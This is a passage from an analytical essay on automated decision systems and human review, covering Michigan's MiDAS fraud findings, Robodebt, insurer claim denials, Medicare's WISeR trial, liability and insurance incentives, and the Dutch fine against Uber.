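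Some of the accused had made mistakes, including two whose cases a phone call might have cleared up. Kristen Mendyk, one of the plaintiffs, admitted reporting the wrong wages but said she had not meant to. The agency sent its letters to an address she had left and collected $5,984 from her. She said she learned of the accusation only after that. Patti Jo Cahoo faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of $7,095 in benefits. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, which she thought she no longer needed because she had stopped claiming benefits.

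In August 2015 the agency turned off the automatic fraud findings. It later agreed to review the old ones as part of a settlement in a federal lawsuit. The review produced a rare measure of how many decisions were wrong among people who had not appealed. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reported 62,784 such cases, involving 49,910 people. AP (2017) reported that the agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70%.

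Accounts of MiDAS often give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) covered. The full review allows a more useful comparison:

| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

The error rate was about half as high when people were involved, though the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. It was still strikingly high. According to the court, staff who made fraud findings used the same decision rules as the software, including the rule that a missing reply meant fraud. Involving people adds little if the rules they must follow prevent them from reaching a different answer.

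The agency's penalty fund grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in a little over a year, which for a while made MiDAS look like a great financial success. Meanwhile, people went bankrupt, and some lost their homes. The state brought criminal charges against 186 people and later dropped the charges.

Michigan eventually refunded $20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, an average of about $520 each. In early 2019 it was still looking for about 500 who had not claimed their money, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019). A separate class action lasted almost nine years and went before the state's Supreme Court twice. It ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people, only about 8% of those who had received refunds. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Bridge Michigan that each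 of them would get back more than they had lost.

### Did the savings last?

The Royal Commission estimated that the government had spent A$971 million on running Robodebt and winding it back, and had saved A$406 million, less than a quarter of what it had expected from the package. The net cost was therefore A$565 million, which the second settlement raises to about A$1.1 billion. That is around A$2,100 for each of the 526,000 people affected, enough to pay for 35 hours of an officer's time per person at A$60 an hour.

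SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost higher, at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.75 billion in debts that the government refunded or cancelled. The smaller figure seems fairer because the government had no right to those debts, so giving them up is not really a cost to taxpayers.

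If the Michigan agency really cut 400 jobs, its careless automation may well have saved it money overall. Families who had lost their homes were left worse off. The refunds returned money the state was never entitled to, so they left the state no worse off than if it had never taken the money. The $20 million settlement equaled about nine months' pay for the 400 workers, at the assumed salary of $70,000. The state is also spending $78 million to replace MiDAS, but it would have needed a new system eventually.

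The two governments also faced very different consequences for similar mistakes. Australia's were severe because courts and a public inquiry dealt with the whole scheme at once. Individual appeals had not stopped the scheme. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing tribunal decisions that raise important points of social security law, so that one person's victory could help others. It also recommended that the welfare agency generally stop recovering a debt while the person disputes it. This would reduce the agency's incentive to delay, because a slow appeal would leave the agency, rather than the claimant, waiting for money.

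### Doctors' signatures and predicted recoveries

US health insurers have kept people in the process, at least formally. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged tests and treatments that were not on Cigna's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the refusals in batches. At that speed, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

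ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Cigna estimated internally that adding one test to its list of automatic refusals would block about 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per claim, and few people will fight an insurer over that amount.

Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, uses no AI and takes place after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. This reasonably answers the charge that Cigna endangered patients, but patients may still be billed for the test. The reply also doesn't show that the doctors exercised any judgement, which matters where state law requires a physician to make the refusal. Patients sued in California in 2023, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of the case continue.

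The case against UnitedHealth concerns care that patients still needed. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with records of earlier patients to predict how long she will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers pressed staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction. A prediction that is accurate on average for 1,000 patients can still be far too short for one who gets an infection in her second week.

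The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. They allege that it used the program to override doctors, and that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. They call this the program's error rate, but it covers only appealed refusals. They also allege that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures were right and applied to the 1,000 wrongful refusals in the earlier example, UnitedHealth would repay about $9,000 and keep the rest of the $5 million.

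UnitedHealth says nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. According to the company, the tool helps staff, families and care providers plan for the patient's needs, and coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let the claims for breach of contract continue and dismissed several others, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them. Neither this ruling nor the one in the Cigna case decided whether the allegations were true.

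In October 2024 the majority staff of a US Senate investigations subcommittee published figures from the insurers' own records. In 2020 UnitedHealth refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay. By 2022 it was refusing 22.7%, and it had been automating more of the process in the meantime. These figures are much better evidence than anything in the lawsuits because they cover all requests, not just those that led to appeals. But they don't show how many of the extra refusals were wrong, or that software caused them. UnitedHealth said the investigators had misrepresented its practices and ignored Medicare rules that call for closer scrutiny of this kind of care.

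### Paying contractors to find waste

On 1 January 2026 Medicare began a six-year trial called WISeR, short for Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and applies to traditional Medicare, which had required advance approval for very few services. Technology companies use AI and other software to help review requests for a short list of treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. A doctor who doesn't request advance approval faces a review before Medicare pays.

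The companies earn a share of the spending they avert. If the share is 15%, a company earns $750 for refusing a $5,000 treatment and nothing for approving it. The company gains from refusing bad treatments, which is the purpose of the trial, but it gains just as much from refusing good ones unless something else stops it.

To guard against this, Medicare requires that a qualified clinician make every refusal and that the companies apply its existing coverage rules. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and patients keep their right to appeal. Medicare can audit the companies, and their pay depends partly on measures of quality. The trial excludes emergency care and treatments that would be risky to delay.

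The clinician is the weakest of these safeguards, because she works for the company that earns the fee, and a signature can take 1.2 seconds. Resubmission and appeals help only patients whose doctors persist. An audit that included unchallenged refusals would be stronger. If Medicare reviewed one refusal in 20 and deducted 20 times the fee for each wrongful one it found, or $15,000 on a $750 fee, a company would on average earn nothing from wrongful refusals.

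The amount Medicare saves will be a poor measure of WISeR's success, since wrongful refusals save money too. To judge the trial, outsiders would need to know how many treatments were wrongly refused, including those that patients gave up on.

### Letting software approve but not refuse

Agencies still need to refuse some claims. US federal agencies estimated that they made $162 billion in improper payments in the 2024 financial year, though this includes underpayments and some valid payments that lacked the right paperwork. Bridge Michigan reports that Michigan's unemployment agency, which had earlier accused innocent people of fraud, paid billions of dollars to fraudsters during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that auditors later identified more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes. A simple automatic check against official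 records could have prevented many of those payments.

Human caseworkers aren't reliably fair either. In *Deciding to Discipline* (2009), the political scientist Sanford Schram and colleagues gave welfare case managers in Florida invented case files that differed in details such as the client's apparent race. A mark against the client, such as an earlier sanction, made case managers more likely to recommend punishing her if she seemed Black or Latina, but not if she seemed white. Software can discriminate too, but an auditor can test for this by running the same file through it twice with only the name changed.

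Automation also helps the many claimants with straightforward cases. Someone who has just lost her job may be unable to pay the rent if her first payment takes six weeks, and software could approve her claim the same day.

One way to keep this benefit is to let software approve claims but allow only a person to refuse them. Suppose an agency gets 10,000 claims of $5,000 each, and software approves the 7,000 clearest. At $20 per review, having people decide the other 3,000 costs $60,000, compared with $200,000 for reviewing everything. If reviewers would catch 60% of the wrongful approvals, checking the 7,000 as well would save more than it cost only if more than about 0.67% of those approvals were wrongful.

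The agency bears the whole loss from a wrongful approval but very little of the harm from a wrongful refusal, so a rule that requires human review is more useful for refusals than for approvals.

Letting software approve claims has drawbacks. Fraudsters can learn what it approves and submit more claims like those, so an agency would still need to cap payments, check identities and sample approved claims. Software can also award too much. Charette describes a US system for rating veterans' disabilities that awarded considerably more than human raters would have, while staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings. Generous approval becomes cruel if the agency demands the money back years later, as Australia did, so claimants who told the truth need some assurance that they can keep approved payments.

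An agency or insurer could also satisfy the rule in name only. It could have someone sign refusals in bulk, or leave doubtful claims in a queue for months without refusing any of them. A deadline would prevent these delays by requiring payment if nobody has decided a claim within, say, 15 days. This would reverse the default that did so much damage in Australia and Michigan, where a claimant's silence counted against her. Under the asymmetric design, if a claimant didn't reply, the agency would only phone or send a second letter, and it could not record a debt or fraud until a person had looked for evidence.

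## Liability, insurance and reputation

An insurer that keeps most of what it wrongly refuses to pay has little financial reason to hire a reviewer. Other firms may have good financial reason to hire one, even where no law requires a person to decide, because victims can sue, insurers can charge careless firms more, a bad mistake can cost the firm its own money, and customers can leave. Each of these pressures raises the firm's loss share, which must exceed 62.5% in the payment example before the firm gains from the $3 review.

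### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care, but under strict liability it pays however careful it was. The British refund rule for deceived bank customers is close to strict liability, while Singapore's list of duties works more like negligence.

The usual economic test of negligence comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a sunken barge. Under his test, a firm is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The $3 review prevents $4.80 of expected harm, so a firm that skips it is negligent. The table shows what each choice would cost the firm per request if every victim with a valid claim sued and won.

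| Firm's choice | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute review | $3.00 | $6.20 |
| Ten-second look | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| No review | $8.00 | $8.00 |

The five-minute review is the cheapest choice under both negligence and strict liability. Its cost advantage is larger under negligence because a careful firm doesn't pay for the thefts its reviewer misses. A negligence rule can therefore give firms a reason to review carefully even when many victims never sue. Compared with no review, the full review pays for itself under negligence if 37.5% of victims recover their losses, against 62.5% under strict liability.

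But under negligence, victims have to prove that the firm was careless, usually from records the firm holds. If only 30% of them can, skipping the review costs the firm $2.40, so it dismisses the reviewer. A victim may also have to show that a reviewer would probably have stopped the thief who stole from her. She can show this if reviewers catch 60% of thieves but not if they catch 40%, so a firm might owe nothing for skipping a mediocre review that was still worth having.

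Courts can also check whether a firm followed a procedure more easily than whether its reviewer paid attention. If a judge accepted the ten-second look as proper care, the firm would spend 10 cents and owe nothing, and its customers would bear the remaining $6.40. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for the harm however careful its review looked.

Making the firm pay for every theft doesn't protect the reviewer's job either. A second automated check that costs 5 cents and stops 60% of wrong requests would bring the firm's total cost to $3.25, so the firm would choose it over the person. A negligence rule may keep a person in place for longer if courts treat the industry's usual practice as the standard of care. Keeping the person helps where reviewers are good, but wastes money where software does better.

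### Firms that can't pay

A judgment-proof firm has too little money to pay the damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the problem in a 1986 paper. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises his result that when harm exceeds a firm's assets, its liability is in effect limited to the capital that victims can reach. The firm ignores any harm above that limit and takes too little care.

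The software fault described earlier has a 2% chance each year of doing $40 million of harm. A monitoring team costs $300,000 a year and halves the chance, which prevents an expected $400,000 of harm. Under strict liability, the team saves the firm 1% of its assets, so a firm with $5 million saves $50,000, and only a firm with more than $30 million would hire the team. Under negligence, a firm that has the team owes nothing, so the team saves it 2% of its assets, and a firm with more than $15 million would hire it. Shavell also found that negligence keeps firms careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, but the firm with $5 million wouldn't hire the team under either rule.

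Owners can deliberately limit the money available to compensate victims by putting a risky service in a separate company and taking the profits out each year. Requiring firms to carry insurance would help, because an insurer could pay the victims and charge firms for the risk. However, if the insurer can't see how careful a firm is, moral hazard may make the firm more careless than it was without insurance.

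### "The chatbot did it"

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him that he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, and he kept a screenshot of the answer. Air Canada refused to pay because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

Air Canada argued, among other things, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 a small claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts, and the award was far too small to pay for a person to check the chatbot's answers. If 1,000 customers had each lost C$650 and ten had sued and won that amount back,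 the airline would have compensated 1% of the losses.

A California statute has barred a similar defence since January 2026. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that the AI was not the cause, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that someone else was also at fault. The victim still has to prove her case, so the law mainly stops firms from using the removal of the last human decision-maker as a defence.

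The European Union's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The directive requires manufacturers to disclose evidence and, as Bauer notes, lets courts presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

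The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, which is its most important limit for the decisions discussed here. A user who loses photographs through a flaw in account-recovery software may have a claim, and so might a patient injured because faulty software led an insurer to refuse treatment. A customer whose bank sends her savings to a thief would not. The directive also places liability on the software's maker, although the insurer or bank using the software usually decides whether to keep a human reviewer. The maker could respond by requiring the companies that use its software to keep one.

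The proposed AI Liability Directive would have covered more of these cases. Victims would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made it easier to get evidence about high-risk systems and to connect a firm's fault to what its AI produced. The European Commission announced the proposal's withdrawal in February 2025, and Bauer reports no successor. In the payment example, if rules like these raised the share of victims who win a negligence case from 30% to 50%, skipping the review would cost the firm $4 instead of $2.40, and the firm would keep the reviewer.

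### What AI vendors promise their customers

A firm that pays for its software's mistakes may try to recover the money from the vendor, but standard software contracts usually prevent it from recovering most of it. They cap the vendor's liability, often at the previous year's fees, exclude indirect losses, and leave the customer to decide whether the output is fit to use. Vendors are more willing to promise to defend customers against copyright claims, which they can manage centrally, than to cover losses from a bad decision about one person's account.

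Suppose the payment firm handles 100,000 requests a year at a software fee of 99 cents each, and its contract caps the vendor's liability at $99,000. If the $40 million fault occurs, the vendor pays 0.25% of the harm, which barely reduces the $35 million the victims bear. The vendor therefore has the least reason of any party to look for the fault, even though it is best placed to fix it.

There is a decent argument for capping the vendor's liability. The vendor doesn't know whether a customer will use the software to answer questions about opening hours or to release $40 million, so if it were liable for everything, it would have to charge both kinds of customer for the risk. The customer also controls the limits on payments and decides whether a person reviews them. A better contract would divide the loss according to who could have prevented it, with the vendor paying for faults in the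 software and the customer paying if it removed a review that the vendor had required.

Some vendors do offer more. *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, a page by the specialist insurer Armilla, describes how a firm called MKIII guaranteed the accuracy of its loan model and insured the guarantee. Lenders can then write the guaranteed accuracy into their contracts.

A vendor can also sell the promise that a capable person will step in when the AI fails. Buyers can't see whether this is true, so Bauer asks how large a payment the vendor would have to pledge for buyers to believe the promise. If the service is worth $10,000 and a client can prove a failure only half the time, the pledge must be at least $20,000 for the client to break even on average. If the checker and the AI rely on the same underlying model, failures are harder to prove and the pledge must be larger. But courts may refuse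 to enforce a payment above the actual loss, and Bauer expects American courts to do so. English courts can enforce a larger payment when it protects a legitimate interest, though Bauer knows of no court that has accepted keeping human experts ready as such an interest. The paper presents a theoretical model by the head of a compliance firm, and its numbers are calibrations, not estimates.

Contracts also can't remove the rights of people who never signed them. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue discrimination claims against Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If such claims succeed, vendors will have a reason to care about decisions even when their contracts make the customer responsible for them.

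### How a premium could reward review

Suppose the law makes the payment firm pay for all the harm, and an insurer charges 25% more than the losses it expects.

| Firm's choice | Expected loss | Premium | Premium plus review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute review | $3.20 | $4.00 | $7.00 |
| Ten-second look | $6.40 | $8.00 | $8.10 |
| No review | $8.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The firm would choose the five-minute review, which costs $3 and lowers the premium by $6. But the insurer has to be able to tell a five-minute review from a ten-second look. If it offers the $4 premium to any firm with a person who approves requests, firms will choose the ten-second look, and the insurer will lose $2.40 per request. It will then raise the premium to $8, and a firm that does the full review will get no discount for the extra four minutes and 50 seconds.

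Like the certifier described earlier, the insurer could plant errors both early and late in a shift. It would also need to know how long reviewers spend on a case, whether they can stop an action without a manager's permission, and which cases never reach them. It would have to repeat these checks after each major software update.

Insurance can't give a firm an incentive to prevent harm it isn't liable for, because the insurer covers only the firm's liabilities. These may be a small part of what its customers lose. If the firm is liable for only a tenth of the harm, the full review costs $3 but saves just 60 cents by lowering the premium from $1.00 to 40 cents, so the firm won't pay for it.

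AI insurers are still working out what to inspect. Fortune (2025) reported on AIUC, a start-up that combines insurance for AI agents with audits and a safety standard called AIUC-1. According to the copy of the standard in myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, a system that flags risky outputs for human review is optional. The check takes place every 12 months, and typical evidence includes a document defining which outputs count as high-risk. This could show that a firm has a policy, but not whether its reviewers catch anything. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC went further for high-risk uses, recommending that the team deploying the AI test it and justify the remaining risk, and that someone independent then validate the assessment.

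Armilla bases its prices on a technical review of each system. Its policy covers financial losses to others from AI errors, including an agent's incorrect decisions and "failures to escalate" cases to a person. The limits are $25 million in total for each insured company and $5 million for each model, so a customer with one model could insure an eighth of the $40 million loss. Armilla launched the cover in April 2025 and raised the total limit to $25 million in January 2026.

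Insurance that covers failures to escalate reduces a firm's reason to pay for staff to receive escalated cases, unless the technical review measures how often the software refers the right cases to them. If it does, the premium rewards the firm for escalating well and for having those staff.

Testudo, another specialist, planned to sell cover to companies that use other firms' generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* lists financial loss, injury, property damage and the disclosure of private data among the risks Testudo would cover, and notes that it would not require invasive, time-consuming audits. Skipping such audits makes the policy easier to buy, but it also makes it harder for the insurer to reward companies for good human review. In Bauer's account of a related model, if an insurer doesn't monitor a firm,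 the firm's clients can't infer anything about its quality from its cover, however large the cover is.

### Insurers that exclude AI

Many insurers have instead begun excluding AI-related claims from their ordinary policies. In January 2026, three standard exclusions for generative AI became available for general liability insurance, which covers businesses against claims for injury and damage. The exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for insurers across the US. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and "advertising injury", such as defamation, arising from generative AI. The second excludes only advertising injury, and the third applies to policies that cover products and completed work.

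*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a count of 4,078 state-level filings of such exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. There had been none in mid-2025. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed exclusions by April, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). A filing allows an insurer to use the wording in a state, but it doesn't show how many customers have it in their policies. Carrier Management (2026) reported in July that nobody would know how widely insurers were using the exclusions until policies came up for renewal.

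These forms matter less for stolen payments and refused benefits than one would expect from the numbers, because general liability policies mainly cover physical harm. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'*, a law firm's overview, describes cyber insurance as the most stable source of cover for AI-related losses. Many cyber insurers still treat an AI-assisted theft like any other. Cover is shrinking faster in policies that protect directors or pay for employment claims, where several insurers have added "absolute" exclusions. Berkley's wording, as Independent Agent quotes it, excludes "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence".

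Rosanes (2026) reported in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that most insurers' wording still did not mention AI in September, which leaves insurers and policyholders to dispute whether AI is covered after a loss. The following month, the head of the insurance broker Marsh warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

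When an insurer excludes AI losses, the firm bears them itself, so a firm with plenty of money has more reason to prevent them. A firm with $5 million still can't pay for a fault that causes $40 million in losses, and its victims now have no insurer to claim from. Larger companies can set up a captive, an insurance company they own, as Fenwick suggests. The group then pays for its own mistakes, which should encourage care.

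The exclusions apply regardless of human review. The broadest standard form excludes any claim arising from generative AI, so a building contractor who used it for one cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim that the estimate contributed to, even if an engineer had carefully checked it. Giving up AI would restore a firm's cover, but supervising it better would not. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, recommends that insurers make good risk management a condition of full cover, as they already do in cyber insurance. It also acknowledges that insurers are struggling to quantify the risk. Their caution is reasonable, because one faulty model could lead to claims from thousands of customers in the same week.

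### Firms that hurt themselves

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. According to a later order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of Knight's eight servers but missed the last one, and no second technician checked the work. When the market opened, a setting meant for the new software activated old code on the eighth server, which kept sending orders even after it had filled the customers' orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, the server made over four million trades.

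Knight bore the loss itself because it had bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares that it didn't want. Knight raised $400 million from investors within days and merged with a rival the next year. The Commission's $12 million penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost.

Knight therefore had a strong financial reason to pay for a second technician, but didn't. Spending $100 on an hour of that person's time for each installation would have been worthwhile if it prevented one such loss in 4.6 million installations. Managers may not have imagined a failure on this scale, and they couldn't learn from experience about a loss the firm would survive at most once. Bearing its own losses leads a firm to respond quickly to mistakes it has already suffered, but less reliably leads it to prevent mistakes it has never seen.

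Knight also shows the limits of human intervention in a fast system. Before the market opened, its software sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them. During the crisis, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the fault spread to those too. A check by a second person before the market opened, or an automatic limit on the total value of trades, would have helped much more than staff improvising afterward.

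*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in early 2026, including six hours in which shoppers could not check out. Amazon's online stores took in about $28 million an hour in 2024. At that rate, permanently losing a tenth of normal sales for six hours would cost about $17 million in revenue, enough to pay for about 170,000 hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour.

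Accounts differ on what Amazon then required of its engineers. According to the Financial Times, as described in *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), senior vice president Dave Treadwell wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that one case, it says, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

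Judging by other accounts, Amazon probably did add human checks, at least for a time. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, in which engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before it took effect. Roytburg wrote that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" in changes to the most important parts of the site. Both sides could be right if the two-review rule covered every change to these systems, made with or without AI. An early version of an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but someone removed the reference before the meeting about the incidents.

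Amazon's cloud business had also introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, after a December 2025 failure that Amazon blames on badly configured access rights. It added these reviews while the company was cutting about 30,000 corporate jobs between October and January. Amazon seems to have valued human review where a mistake could stop its own sales, while expecting to need fewer people overall.

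Banks are similarly careful with their own accounts. The advisers interviewed in *Banks are using AI to review loans* (Lugo, 2026) say that banks use AI to update credit scores and property values in loan files, but people still decide how much money to set aside for bad loans. The main obstacle to using AI for that estimate is that auditors and regulators need to know which factors it considered and why the estimate differs from one loan to the next. This evidence is the impressions of a few advisers rather than a survey, though the advisers agree with one another.

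This review also costs little relative to what it protects. If five people each spend ten hours at $100 an hour on the estimate for 10,000 loans, the review costs 50 cents per loan. Their decision affects the bank's reported profit, and outsiders will question them about it. A customer whose account the same bank froze has much less power to demand an explanation.

### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank bring people back

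In 2024 Klarna's AI assistant took over customer-service work, much of it previously done by outside contractors. In May 2025 chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person. Klarna began recruiting people to work flexible hours from home, starting with a small pilot.

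This added to the automated service rather than restoring the old one. By November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of more agents than it did at launch. Software now handles most questions, and people are available for customers who need or want them.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia came closer to a full reversal. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. Staff said calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted the jobs were not redundant, and let the 45 workers choose to stay in their roles, move to other roles or leave. It did not promise to stop using the bot.

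In both cases, the companies gave service quality or workload as the reason, and neither said it needed people to stop fraud or wrongful decisions. This makes sense, because callers notice a long wait or a useless answer immediately, and managers can count calls every day. If two in 1,000 approved requests come from thieves, the other 998 customers may still be happy with the service. Bringing back agents to answer questions doesn't necessarily restore a human check, because those agents may not be able to stop or change what the software does.

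The Commonwealth Bank case depended on employees who could see that the figures were wrong and a union that could challenge them. A firm that uses a contractor's call centre may not face this pressure, because the contractor's staff are easier to replace and their union, if they have one, has no dispute with the firm.

### When these pressures are strong enough

| Case | Who could see the mistake | How soon | What the person harmed could do | Result |
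|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | The firm and the whole market | Minutes | The firm had lost its own money | Rescue and merger |
| Commonwealth Bank | Staff and callers | Weeks | Staff could challenge the cuts through their union | 45 jobs restored |
| Air Canada | A customer with a screenshot | Weeks | Bring a small claim | About C$812 |
| Phone number moved to a thief | The victim, who may not know how it happened | Hours or days | Leave the carrier, or sue it with difficulty | Carrier bears little of the loss |
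| Wrongly refused medical claim | The patient, if she recognises the error | Months | Appeal, though few do | Insurer usually keeps the money |

Liability and reputation lead a firm to keep a reviewer when people can see the harm and trace it to the firm, the firm soon bears the consequences, and the person harmed can sue or leave. If any one of these conditions fails, the firm may avoid those consequences. Suppose 80% of victims notice the loss, half of those can trace it to the firm, 80% of those do so before the deadline for a claim, and 30% of those claim and recover their full loss. The firm then pays for 9.6% of the harm, close to the 10% in the payment example. It would keep the $3 reviewer if it paid for 62.5%, but that would require all four figures to be above 62.5%, and most of them far above it.

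Improving only one of these factors therefore has a limited effect. If better access to evidence doubled the share who win from 30% to 60%, the firm's loss share would rise to about 19%. The firm would then have more reason to use holds, payment caps and a second automated check, and to have a person review the riskiest tenth of requests. But reviewing every request would still cost $3 per request and save the firm only 92 cents.

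## Laws that require a human decision

A legislature can order a firm to keep a human reviewer when lawsuits, insurers and customers give the firm too little reason to do so. Some laws only require a person to take part. Others require that a person be able to overturn the result, or that the system stay within fixed limits whether or not anyone is watching. The table shows roughly what each requirement would cost in the payment example.

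| What the law demands | Examples | Cost per request | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person takes part | Two pilots in an airliner; a physician for medical refusals in California | 10 cents, for a ten-second look | Pay for a signature |
| A person can overturn the result | European privacy and AI law | $3, for a five-minute review | Grant the power on paper and discourage its use |
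| The system stays within limits | US rules on access to stock exchanges | 15 cents, for a $1,000 cap with a person handling larger requests | Set the limit too high to matter |

An inspector can easily check whether a person took part in a decision, but requiring this achieves the least, since a tired reviewer with ten seconds per request stops only about 6% of the wrong ones. Requiring that the reviewer have real power to overturn the decision achieves more but is harder to verify. Fixed limits are easy to test, because an inspector can submit a request that exceeds one. But they work only on things a computer can measure, such as money, and could not determine whether a patient still needs a nursing home.

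### Article 22 and meaningful involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must still let the person give their side, contest the decision and have a human review it.

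A decision counts as solely automated if it had no meaningful human involvement. In guidance from 2018, European privacy regulators said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. A firm can't escape Article 22 by having someone routinely apply whatever the software produces. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), a March 2025 draft from the Dutch regulator similarly requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to do so when a case calls for it.

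Courts have enforced the test. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that Uber's staff had reviewed some drivers' accounts before the company closed them for suspected fraud, but in 2023 an appeal court found that the reviews had been little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's highest court ruled on Schufa, a German credit agency that scores people for lenders. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score, so firms can't avoid Article 22 by splitting the scoring and the final decision between them.

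Article 22 gives people much less protection against fraud. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement. When a bank automatically pays a thief from a customer's account, it is approving a request rather than refusing one, and the customer would have to argue that the payment was a decision about her.

### The Uber fine

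On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824.99 million against Uber for conduct between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how passengers rated them. It temporarily blocked drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently blocked drivers whose ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Blocked drivers earned nothing through Uber. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, described a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

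Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* gives two examples of what the software treated as fraud: taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare, and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. A person could sometimes have cleared up a suspected fraud quickly, for instance by finding that a road had been closed.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French regulator through a human rights group. It moved to the Netherlands because Uber has its European headquarters there. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, over information for drivers, and €290 million in 2024, over sending their data to the United States. Uber is contesting both fines.

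Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. In 2021, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026) quotes a company statement that the policies were "discontinued years ago". Uber has appealed, which suspends payment under Dutch law.

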